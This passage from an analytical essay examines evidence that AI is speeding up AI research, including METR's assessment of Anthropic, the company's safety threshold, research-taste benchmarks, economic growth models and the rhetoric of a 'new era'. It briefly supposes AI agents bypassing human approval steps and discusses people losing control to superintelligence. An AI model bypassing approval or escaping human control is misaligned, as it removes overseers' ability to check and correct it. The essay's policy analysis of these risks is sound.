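Luuk makes an exception for purely digital work, where an agent can run many tests quickly and in parallel. This exception is large because most AI research is digital. Chan and colleagues note that AI agents can change a system, observe the result and see which changes speed up their own progress. Slow physical tests therefore do little to stop the software loop, although some digital tests are slow too, such as a three-month training run. Physical tests are more likely to delay the advances that follow,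 such as new medicines and materials. They could also keep AI from improving at biology as quickly as at programming, because its training data would have to come from slower and more expensive experiments.

Institutions can also delay work, even when it is digital. When Luuk made agents wait for permission to take certain steps in the digital setting, the superintelligent agent's advantage over the regular one fell from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. Because the superintelligent agent wasted so little time on bad ideas, waiting took up a much larger share of its total time than of the regular agent's. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's emphasis on institutions, as long as the AI cannot bypass the approval process.

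### What data would settle the disputes

AI companies could learn a lot about how much compute limits progress by giving randomly chosen teams extra researchers or extra compute and comparing their results. Cunningham and colleagues suggest making this cheaper by using AI labour instead of human researchers. Companies could also ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both, which would be cheaper still. If doubling the staff alone achieved almost nothing, compute would probably hold back a software explosion. Companies could also publish how large an experiment must be for its results to apply to a frontier model, and whether that size grows as models grow.

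Ord suggests requiring frontier companies to report their generation times, especially for the main training run and for later training by trial and error. A fall from three months to one would matter less by itself than evidence about how much further generation times could fall.

Resolving the dispute over hard tasks requires better measurements of what AI contributes to research. Companies could give some researchers a newer model and others an older one, and compare how much each group achieves. They could also report what share of technical advances AI produces and how much they spend on running AI for research. OpenAI revealed in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown a hundredfold in six months. This growth is hard to interpret without the share itself, which could have risen from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%.

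To test his argument about the physical world, Luuk proposes studying real AI agents in fields where feedback takes different lengths of time. If more capable agents sped up slow laboratory science as much as they sped up programming, that would cast doubt on his argument.

Only the companies have most of this information, so Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report it in a standard form to governments and independent auditors. Ord warns that even with this data, it may be unclear whether a loop near the threshold has crossed it, because measures of AI ability are rough. The loop could also strengthen or weaken over time, so he recommends tracking those changes as well as whether it has crossed the threshold.

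## What measurements inside AI companies show

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, Anthropic let METR, a Berkeley non-profit that tests frontier AI models, examine some of this information. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It published its findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

METR estimated that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, where it is clear what counts as success. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR considers the estimate highly uncertain and would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

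METR spent eleven weeks on the work, using the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. It interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, the compute used in each kind of training, and Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its research. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

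### The index behind the estimate

METR's main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. A single benchmark is a poor guide to long-run progress, because it is too hard for early models and too easy for later ones. The Epoch index gets round this by giving every model a capability C and every benchmark a difficulty D, along with a number a for how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. The model's expected score on the benchmark is then:

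1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Software finds the values that best fit all the known scores together. This lets researchers compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models link the tests.

Suppose a is 0.1 and a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, so it scores 50%. A successor ten index points higher would score 73%, and two further gains of ten points would raise the score to 88% and then 95%. Progress seems to slow in the raw scores, although the index rises steadily. "Twice as fast" therefore means gaining twice as many index points a year. Models may not be becoming useful twice as quickly, because index points may differ in practical value.

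By this measure, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The result depends on which models METR counts. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that the released models alone could show a single jump, at Anthropic's Mythos, in an otherwise unchanged trend. Including recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, but including other developers' models lowered it to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Other choices in the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. All of these are above 1, so Anthropic has probably sped up, but it is very uncertain by how much.

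### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

Progress in AI can speed up without help from AI. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability measures, and linked it to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. People developed the new training method behind these models. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* analyses another jump, in the two months between Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Anthropic credited that jump to human research, not AI assistance.

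METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. If the effects of the different causes add together, progress without AI would now be about 1.2 times as fast as before October 2025, and AI raises that to 1.9 times. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, though it thinks factors other than AI probably influenced the speed-up in late 2025.

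Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing.

METR found no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further acceleration over the next year, which counts against the view that a compute shortage will soon stop the loop. But Anthropic's redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell whether METR found good evidence that compute is not a bottleneck or just no sign yet that it is.

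Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the full case is stronger than the public one. That may be right, but METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. Publishing everything would therefore probably narrow the dispute but not end it.

### The August report and the threshold

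In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) stated that AI had significantly sped up the company's research, though "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR also read the private version, which was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private version's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

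The wording matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much to the research. Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at that rate and AI is a plausible cause, as opposed to growth in compute or other inputs (Cotra, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, which is meant as an early warning.

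Anthropic changed its public position in November, while preparing to sell shares to the public. At the start of the month, it told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed from current ones. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, reads METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

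The published measurements cannot show whether she is right, because 2 lies well inside the interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It seems sensible for an early warning to take expectations into account, because the company can then act before the data are clear. But because the announcement relies on expectations, it is only weak evidence about how fast research is going now.

### From more code to better AI

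The companies' own figures for code look much more dramatic than a doubling. Chan and colleagues report that AI was writing 80% of Anthropic's code by May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage in January 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer there merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

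A large gain in coding can lead to a much smaller gain in AI progress, because writing code is only one part of AI research. Researchers also have to decide what to try and work out what the results mean, and testing their ideas takes compute. The better methods they find are only one source of progress, since companies also improve models by training them on more chips.

Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own opinion, used the extra code to estimate how much more productive Anthropic's researchers had become. Assuming that each line was as good and as concise as before, he concluded that coding agents alone had made them more than twice as productive (Kwa, 2026). Some of his colleagues disagree. In a simple formula where coding has a weight of one-third in research and everything else stays the same, eight times as much code only doubles research output, because the cube root of eight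 is two.

Cotra works backward, asking how much faster researchers must be working if AI has doubled the pace of overall progress. If better methods used to provide half of the growth in capability and larger training runs the other half, methods must now improve three times as fast, assuming compute keeps growing as before. If methods used to provide two-thirds of the growth, they must improve 2.5 times as fast.

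Cotra then assumes that research labour and compute for experiments matter about equally, so that progress in methods rises with the square root of labour. Tripling the rate of progress would therefore take nine times the labour. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so the necessary speed-up keeps growing. She roughly estimates that the speed-up needed today is tenfold, equivalent to each researcher doing ten days' work in one. She does not think Anthropic could have got the same effect by hiring any number of extra people.

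Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly twelvefold speed-up, which is close to her estimate. But by the same arithmetic, a twofold gain in labour, the minimum in Kwa's models, would make overall progress only 1.2 or 1.3 times as fast. That is about what the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for this year, according to Mowshowitz.

So AI may be helping researchers far more than the amount of code suggests, or something else may be speeding up progress. The square-root rule could also be wrong. It assumes that the elasticity of substitution between researchers and experiments is 1, while Whitfill and Wu's two estimates were 2.58 and roughly zero. A much smaller speed-up in researchers' work would be enough to double progress if researchers can easily replace experiments, but no speed-up would be enough if they can't replace them at all.

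Anthropic also measures the share of research and development work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision, which is closer to a measure of research than code is. That share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates from the company's data that Claude will lead internal research by mid-2027 and come near full automation by the end of that year. This assumes that the remaining work is no harder to hand over than the first 26% was, but companies probably hand over the easiest work first. Also, if AI did 26% of the work and people did the rest at their old speed, output would be only about 1.35 times what people could produce alone. Any larger gain would have to come from AI helping with the work that people still lead.

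OpenAI has published similar measures. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its staff were writing code faster and running more experiments, but OpenAI expected overall progress to speed up less than coding and experiments had, because research has many possible bottlenecks.

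OpenAI followed this in November with *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), which added the company's own version of the Epoch index. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents could finish 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to running trained models. Some researchers were using up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day. That spending shows how heavily OpenAI relies on agents, but it doesn't measure research output.

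### Why feeling faster is weak evidence

People can badly misjudge how much AI helps them at work. In a 2025 trial, METR gave 16 experienced open-source programmers tasks in projects they knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. The programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster.

METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, but some programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, and others held back tasks they did not want to do without it. The new data therefore probably left out many of the tasks where AI helps most. METR thought AI was probably speeding programmers up by early 2026, but could not reliably say by how much.

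The original trial tested tools that are now far out of date, so it is weak evidence about today's agents, but it is still a good reason to distrust a survey in which engineers put their own speed-up at fourfold or twelvefold. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the risk report that Anthropic had published in February. It wrote that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse and the framing was poor. METR found that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion.

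It is also unclear what people who answer such surveys mean by "four times as productive." They could mean that an engineer writes four times as much code, finishes four times as many projects, or does a year's research in three months. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* doubts that the claim was true in the last sense. It asks Anthropic to publish precise definitions and its leaders' own estimates, and suggests that a third party run the surveys.

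### Tests of research judgement

The most direct comparison of AI with human researchers is *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which tests how well each chooses experiments. A person or AI does better on the test by reaching a given result with less computing. The test had eight open-ended tasks in AI research, on subjects such as choosing training data and training language models. The person or AI under test decided which experiments to run and interpreted the results, while the same AI agent always wrote the code, so differences in coding skill did not affect the outcome.

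Each attempt could use one H100, an Nvidia chip for AI, for up to 40 hours. The 24 human experts included people who had recently worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At least two experts tried each task, and the best attempt became the standard. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as this standard, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. On average, an attempt cost $282 for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert.

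The efficiency of the best models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But the quality of their final solutions, regardless of how much computing they used, doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no significant acceleration. Both trends can hold because a lot of computing late in an attempt may add very little to the score, so a slightly better researcher can reach an expert's final score much earlier without finding a far better solution.

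Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for inventions, defined as solutions with at least one structural component that did not exist in the literature. They found none in 540 final solutions by 18 models, or in about 1,600 experiments from the most efficient runs. None of the human experts' solutions counted as an invention either, so the tasks may have been too short to need one, and the result may not show that AI is incapable of creative research.

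Real research is also messier than these tasks. For four of them, Jaffe and Sherburn ran a version that hid the scoring method, as real research problems often do. Opus 5.0, an earlier model, fell from 1.12 times the experts' efficiency to 0.54 times. With only four tasks, the drop is not statistically significant, and the comparison is unfair to the AI because the experts had known the scoring method. The strongest experts measured how much results varied by chance and ignored improvements smaller than that, whereas Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check. Every task also came with a problem to solve, so the test did not cover choosing which problems are worth solving.

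These gaps matter for forecasts. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Model, a published model of AI take-off, its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that the trend will continue and applies equally to frontier research.

METR tests a wider range of skills by measuring the length of tasks that AI can complete. It times people on each task, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. A model with a twelve-hour length fails about half of the tasks that take a person twelve hours. This length had been doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

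In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added much longer and more open-ended tasks (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Some abilities continued to grow exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that call for judgement than at coding. When METR asked the models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor said he was not surprised that they fell short on open-ended work.

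One likely reason is that companies train models by trial and error on problems whose answers a computer can check, whereas it may take months to find out whether a research direction was good. METR's estimate of 1.9 comes from well-specified tasks, where this training helps most, so it could overstate how close Anthropic is to automating its research as a whole.

### What a threefold or tenfold speed-up would look like

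A tenfold speed-up in research labour would look very different in these data from a tenfold speed-up in AI progress. The table shows how much extra labour faster progress would require under Cotra's assumptions, if better methods used to provide between half and two-thirds of the growth in capability and task length used to double every four months.

| Pace of AI progress | Labour speed-up needed at first | Time for one year of progress at the old pace | Doubling time for task length | Progress during an eleven-week assessment |
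|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 6 to 9 times | 6 months | 2 months | 5 months |
| 3 times | 16 to 25 times | 4 months | 6 weeks | 8 months |
| 10 times | 210 to 360 times | 5 weeks | 12 days | 2 years |

A threefold pace would be hard to tell from the present one. After a year of data, the top of METR's interval is 2.8, so Anthropic could already be close to that pace. If the pace rose to three tomorrow, the company's staff might notice within a few months that internal models were improving unusually fast. The public might see only one surprisingly good release, which could just as well come from a single new idea.

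Inside the company, a tenfold pace would be obvious within weeks, because each month would bring almost a year of progress, but it would be much harder to measure. The length of tasks AI can complete would double thirty times in a year, a billionfold increase, so existing tests would stop being useful well before the year ended. Evaluators could not develop new tests in time either, because timing people on a three-month project takes three months, during which AI would make two and a half years of progress.

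Evaluators with the kind of access METR had could confirm such an acceleration, but an eleven-week assessment would be badly out of date by the time they finished it. Everyone else would depend on what the company released or chose to report. Chan and colleagues point out that existing reporting laws either do not adequately cover a company's use of AI in its own research or do not specify which figures it must report.

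## Whether this is a new era, and what the comparison implies for policy

The phrase "a new era in history" implies a lasting change in society as a whole, like those that came with farming and industry. Even making research ten times faster inside one company would not by itself begin one. People often use the phrase more loosely. In Summers and Brunnermeier (2025), a conversation between two economists, Lawrence Summers said that "with quite high probability, we are in a new era of progress". He began with the changes his grandmother had lived through, such as electrification and a steep fall in child deaths.

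Changes in daily life are hard to measure on a single scale, but economists can estimate how fast the world economy grows, so one rough test of a new era is whether output has started to double much faster than before.

### Growth as a series of modes

Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky's opponent in the debates over a sudden take-off, developed the best-known version of this test. His *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) found that three modes of steady exponential growth fit estimates of world output over two million years well.

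| Mode | Time for output to double | Speed compared with the previous mode | Doublings while the mode dominated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | About 250 times as fast | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | About 140 times as fast | More than 9.2 by 2000 |

In Hanson's model, the industrial mode by itself doubles output every 6.3 years. World output has never actually doubled that fast, and the model treats the world as still partway through a slow change from farming. In his 2008 IEEE Spectrum essay, *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson instead used the observed doubling time of about 15 years.

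A faster-growing mode, like AI's share of output today, can grow for a long time before it noticeably affects the total. If farmers start as 1% of a population that is otherwise foragers and double in number every 909 years, they need about 6,000 years to match the foragers' numbers.

Hanson combined an old mode with output x and a new one with output y using this formula:

total output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

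The number *a* measures how far the new mode replaces the old one. It was 2.4 for farming, which competed with foraging for land and labour, so the switch was fairly sharp. For industry it was only 0.094. Better farming freed workers for industry, and industry in turn improved farming, so the change took centuries.

If a fourth mode were faster than industry by a similar factor, output would double every one to two and a half weeks. Hanson's later essay gives a range of a week to a month. If the change came as gradually as the Industrial Revolution, he wrote, the economy would be doubling every year within three years of first leaving its normal range. It might grow a millionfold in the next two years.

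He thought the most likely cause was machines that do most mental work as well as people. About two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages, and a factory can make a machine much faster than parents and schools can raise a worker. His argument doesn't need recursive self-improvement, because an unlimited supply of cheap labour would be enough. The machines he had in mind were software copies of scanned human brains, not trained AI systems.

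### What two or three transitions can support

Hanson's forecast extrapolates from very few jumps, and small changes in the model change it a lot. The same data also fit a version with four growth modes, where the added mode covers the early Industrial Revolution and has a doubling time of 58 years. In that version, the next doubling time could be anything from about three weeks to four years.

The timing is even less certain. If industry had lasted for as many doublings as foraging or farming did, the next mode would have arrived by 1996. Hanson was aware of these weaknesses, and wrote in the abstract of a later version only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century.

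His preferred model has also fit the data poorly since he published it. In the model, industry overtakes the older mode in 2020. Total growth at that point is the average of the two modes' own rates, which are about 11% and less than 0.1% a year. World output should therefore have been growing by about 5.5% a year by 2020, but the recent rate is roughly 3%.

The early data are poor too. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel traced a widely used set of population estimates for 10,000 to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Hanson's series relies on the same estimates for much of the farming era, and on only two population estimates for everything before 10,000 BC.

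Garfinkel mainly argued against the rival theory that growth has sped up continuously as the economy has got larger. Paul Christiano's *Hyperbolic growth* gives the figures that make this theory attractive. World output took about 1,000 years to double after AD 0, and the next doublings took about 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years. But the doubling after those, which ended in 1995, took 20 years, and the one after that has taken longer.

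Hanson and Christiano both used estimates by the economist Bradford DeLong, so they disagree about how to interpret much the same numbers. A commenter on Garfinkel's essay argued that Hanson's kind of model fits the years after 1500 badly, even though it has more adjustable parameters, which should help it fit. Garfinkel thinks a one-off change around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well as continuous acceleration.

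We can be confident that growth has changed dramatically at least once, but much less confident that such changes follow a law that predicts another. Hanson's strongest point is the modest one that people who had seen only steady growth in their own era would have been wrong to conclude that nothing faster was possible.

### The most influential time in history

Philosophers have also compared eras by asking when people can do the most to shape the long-run future. The British philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in 2011 that "we live during the hinge of history", and that humanity will survive its most dangerous period if it acts wisely in the next few centuries. He had made a similar claim in 1984, but he never argued for it at length.

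*Are We Living at the Hinge of History?* (MacAskill, 2020) concludes that the present is quite unlikely to be the hinge of history, but identifies two views that could support the claim. The first is that new technologies have made extinction unusually likely for now, but the danger will fall once people become wiser or settle other planets. The second is that AI will soon let whoever controls it fix their values in place for the rest of history.

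He defined a time's influence as the expected good someone can do then by spending a given amount of resources directly instead of investing them. This matters to a donor who can give now or later. At a real return of 5% a year, money grows 17,000-fold in two centuries, so a donor who cares equally about all generations should spend it now only if today's opportunities are exceptional.

MacAskill's main argument treats us as a random sample of everyone who will ever live. If people settled 0.1% of the stars in the Milky Way, a trillion trillion people could still be to come. Before we look at any evidence about our own time, the chance that we are among the million most influential people would then be one in a million trillion. He also argues that influence has grown over time because knowledge has. An educated European in 1600 had no idea how vast the future might be and held many moral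 beliefs we now reject, so people in the future may be better placed to help than we are.

Mogensen (2022) replied in *The Hinge of History Hypothesis* that the first argument assumes humanity will survive to settle the stars, whereas Parfit called this time a hinge because humanity's survival is in doubt. If N is the number of people to come, in millions, the prior probability should be the average of 1/N over all possible futures, including those in which N is small. If there is a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion people is the last, that average is at least one in 77,000, more than ten trillion times MacAskill's figure.

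The one in 77,000 figure is so small partly because it is the chance for one person. If this generation is the last, it must be the most influential of those remaining, so the chance for the generation as a whole is at least 10%.

Mogensen also doubted that influence has been growing. People in the past shaped everything that came after them, including our opportunities. MacAskill can call them less influential only by counting some of what they did as investment. Mogensen found the line between investment and direct spending unclear. For example, recruiting more altruists counts as investment, but changing a society's values in other ways seems to count as direct spending.

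I think Mogensen's reply greatly weakens the argument from a low prior. Strong evidence can also overcome a low prior. A particular lottery ticket is very unlikely to win, but someone who sees its number in the published results has good reason to believe that it won.

The answer matters less to governments than to donors. A government deciding whether to regulate AI needs to know whether the next few years will bring important decisions that are hard to reverse. That could be true even if a later century turned out to be more influential.

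### A century in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which MacAskill later wrote with Fin Moorhouse, is one of the fullest accounts of what such years might be like. They ask readers to imagine every discovery and invention made between 1925 and 2025 arriving within ten years of 1925. On that timeline, the first person walks on the Moon in mid-1929. Scientists discover nuclear fission in 1926, and the first atomic bomb test follows about 200 days later. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

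MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that technology would speed up more than people and institutions. If everything sped up equally, the same history would just happen faster. They compare the mismatch to technology advancing at its usual pace while everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the Cuban missile crisis negotiations, thought the American government would have chosen a much riskier course with only 24 hours to decide.

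Some delays are required by law. The US Food and Drug Administration must announce advisory committee meetings at least 15 days ahead, and its key meeting on the first Covid vaccine took place almost a month after the trial results. If technology advanced ten times faster than usual, forty years' worth of change would fit into a four-year term of office, and taking two years to pass a law would be like taking twenty years now.

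The thought experiment shows what such a decade would demand of governments, but it isn't evidence that one is coming. For evidence, MacAskill and Moorhouse rely on growth rates. They estimate that total human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while AI cognitive work is growing more than 500 times as fast. Once AI does a comparable amount of research, the total should grow far faster than it ever has. This argument faces the same limits as the software loop.

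A uniform tenfold speed-up is also a simplification, because fields that depend on slow experiments would speed up least. A computer security agency would therefore need to start acting faster long before a drug regulator would.

Slow institutions can also give people more time to respond, since a hospital that takes years to approve a new system delays its harms as well as its benefits. But as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge, slow adoption does not protect against attackers.

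MacAskill and Moorhouse want governments to start preparing before any intelligence explosion begins. They recommend spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries, so that no small group controls the most powerful AI, and removing rules that needlessly stop officials from using advanced AI. They also want early work on questions that no existing institution handles well, such as whether AI systems could have rights and who may claim resources in space. Future AI could help with some of this, but agreeing to share power is much easier before anyone knows who will hold it.

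### Clark's lecture to the IMF

Jack Clark told several hundred government and finance officials in Bangkok on 17 October 2026 that the singularity had begun. In *Import AI 480*, he uses the word in roughly its popular sense, to mean a period when science and technology advance faster than people can make sense of them.

His evidence was mostly about AI doing science. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test covering many academic subjects, had risen from 8% in January 2025 to 67.7%. He also described a new set of 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first scored in the high eighties (percent), but it disputed some of the experts' answers. The experts checked and found subtle errors of their own in several cases, which brought the model's final score to 49 out of 50.

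The physics test is impressive evidence of ability, but it fits Clark's definition less well because the experts could follow the model's objections and correct their work. A singularity in his sense should produce a growing backlog of results that nobody has had time to understand. Researchers could measure that backlog, for example by tracking how long mathematicians take to understand AI proofs, but Clark offered only examples.

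Clark expects the main economic effect to come from research. The world has about ten million scientists, and he asked the audience to imagine them directing a billion virtual ones. He said American output could reach $44 trillion by 2030 if AI can do a broad range of tasks by itself and spreads quickly.

Anthropic's economists modelled three scenarios, and that figure comes from the most extreme. According to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *Anthropic宣布奇点已至！SI或把美国GDP推上44万亿美元* (2026), they expect US output of $33.5 trillion in 2030, at 2025 prices, without any additional effect from AI. The modest scenario adds 1.6% to this, the substantial one 8.3% and the extreme one 32.4%. Another Chinese report, 财联社's *Anthropic联合创始人：AI有望令美国GDP提升近50% 但恐超出人类掌控* (2026), gives the gain as nearly 50%, which seems to compare 2030 with today's economy.

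In the extreme scenario, American growth reaches 15.4% a year by about 2030, which would double output in a little under five years. No large rich economy has grown that fast, but this doubling time is only slightly shorter than the 6.3 years Hanson gave for the industrial mode by itself, and far longer than his two weeks. Growth could accelerate further, but by Hanson's standard the scenario would not yet be a new mode. It also assumes the rapid spread through the economy that Narayanan and Kapoor reject. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's Clark Urges Governments to Prepare for AI-Driven Science* (2026) mentions an IMF staff note with a similar caution, that the gains will depend on infrastructure and adoption.

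Clark asked governments to build laboratories, robots and ways to test new drugs quickly, so that discoveries do not pile up unused. But he also asked them for "unusual and serious rules" for AI companies, and thought the world should "go slowly and deliberately" in developing the technology. He said that biological research should have the strictest human oversight, and that companies like his own will have to decide how closely people supervise AI that does AI research.

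Much of the programme is compatible with restraint, because more laboratories would be useful at any pace of AI development. Data centres are harder to reconcile with restraint, because the same chips can run virtual scientists or train a more powerful model, and investors who have paid for the chips will want them used.

### What the images suggest

Clark called his lecture *Inside the Event Horizon*, after the boundary around a black hole past which nothing can return. People who argue about AI's future use several such images, and each suggests a different role for governments.

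| Image | What it suggests to a policymaker | Where it fits badly |
|---|---|---|
| Take-off | Beyond a certain speed a pilot has to leave the ground, so the time to decide is before then | A company can stop a training run at any point |
| Event horizon | Nobody can turn back, so rules come too late | Clark used it while asking for rules and a slower pace |
| Adolescence | The danger is real but passes, so the aim is to get through it | Most teenagers grow up, but nobody knows how often civilisations do |
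| Electricity | Society has decades to adapt, and should regulate uses | Electric motors did not help to design better motors |

*The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) opens with a scene from the film of Carl Sagan's novel *Contact*, in which an astronomer says she would ask an alien civilisation how it survived its "technological adolescence" without destroying itself. Amodei thinks humanity is entering a similar stage, which he calls "both turbulent and inevitable".

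Clark ended his lecture with Sagan too, and MacAskill takes the phrase "time of perils" from Sagan and believes Sagan influenced Parfit. Several prominent people describe the present as a dangerous passage to maturity, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because they are partly repeating one astronomer's idea. Sagan's original passage was also less fatalistic than some later uses. He wrote that the civilisations that survive "place limits on what may and what must not be done".

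It is not clear whether changing a metaphor changes what people want governments to do. In 2011, though, the psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky gave people a short report about crime in a fictional city, which described crime either as a beast preying on the city or as a virus infecting it. People who read the beast version were more likely to favour policing and punishment, and less likely to favour social reform, than people who read the virus version.

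Gerard Steen and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2014, adding a version with no metaphor, and found that the metaphor made no difference. Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in 2015 that public opinion about crime had since shifted, and found the effect again with revised measures. An effect this sensitive to how researchers measure it is probably small. These experiments were about crime, on which most people already have opinions. Views about AI may be less settled and so easier to sway, but that is a guess.

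### The case against talking of a new era

Critics worry most that such language makes a choice look like a fact of nature. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) quotes an employee of a large AI company who expected people to permanently lose control of their future to a superintelligence, "which we cannot stop at this point". The employee did not prefer this outcome, but Teslo was struck by how casually he described it, and asks where most of humanity is supposed to have agreed to it.

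The employee may be right that he cannot stop it, and even that his company cannot, because its competitors would carry on. But governments acting together might still be able to. Amodei's essay has a similar problem. He calls the belief that doom is inevitable false and self-fulfilling, but he also calls the passage itself inevitable. If people believe they cannot choose whether or when to build powerful AI, they are less likely to try.

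Another objection is that this language benefits those who sell the technology. Clark spoke while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in November, as 财联社 pointed out. A forecast that AI could add trillions of dollars to the economy is useful to such a company. His warnings about losing control are harder to explain as salesmanship, since they invite regulation. Clark acknowledged the conflict in his introduction to the printed lecture, describing himself as both a narrator of what is happening in AI and one of the people causing it. The forecast may still be right, but his interest is a good reason to check it carefully.

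Vallor (2024), in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, argues that calling AI "superhuman" does harm beyond marketing. She says the term devalues human agency, whether the speaker wants to excite people or frighten them, because it treats fast problem-solving as the whole of being human. AI has become much better at solving problems since she wrote, which makes its abilities harder to dismiss. But this doesn't weaken her point that being better at physics gives a system no authority over how people should live.

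Talk of a new era could also be used to justify exceptional powers. A government might argue that ordinary debate is too slow to keep up with a century of change in a decade, and take control of data centres or decide by decree who may use the best models. Emergency powers are usually meant to end with the emergency, but powers justified by a new era would have no obvious end point. This danger is especially awkward for MacAskill and Moorhouse, who warn that whoever controls superintelligence could seize power. Tighter control of AI by a single government might prevent some disasters but make such a seizure easier.

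Amodei shares part of this worry. He criticises the attitude that "no action is too extreme when the fate of humanity is at stake", because in practice it leads to backlash. He would begin with limited rules and gather evidence on whether stronger ones are needed, though he sees a decent chance they eventually will be.

### The cost of understating a real transition

Avoiding dramatic language also has drawbacks if the change is real. Clark's example is that he 
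told governments for ten years that they would need electricity and data centres to benefit from AI, and few listened. Data centres are now concentrated in the United States, China and increasingly the Middle East, and prices are rising. Clark's company needs data centres, so he had an interest in giving this advice, but governments that ignored it now have fewer options.

Teslo is critical of where the AI companies think they are going, but she also thinks the rest of society dismissed them too quickly. She considers their beliefs sincere, not "marketing hype". People who assumed it was all hype stayed out of the debate, which left the companies to decide what a good future would look like. Clark made a related point in the title of his May lecture at Oxford, "Explore the future, or retreat from the present", printed in *Import AI 458* (Clark, 2026).

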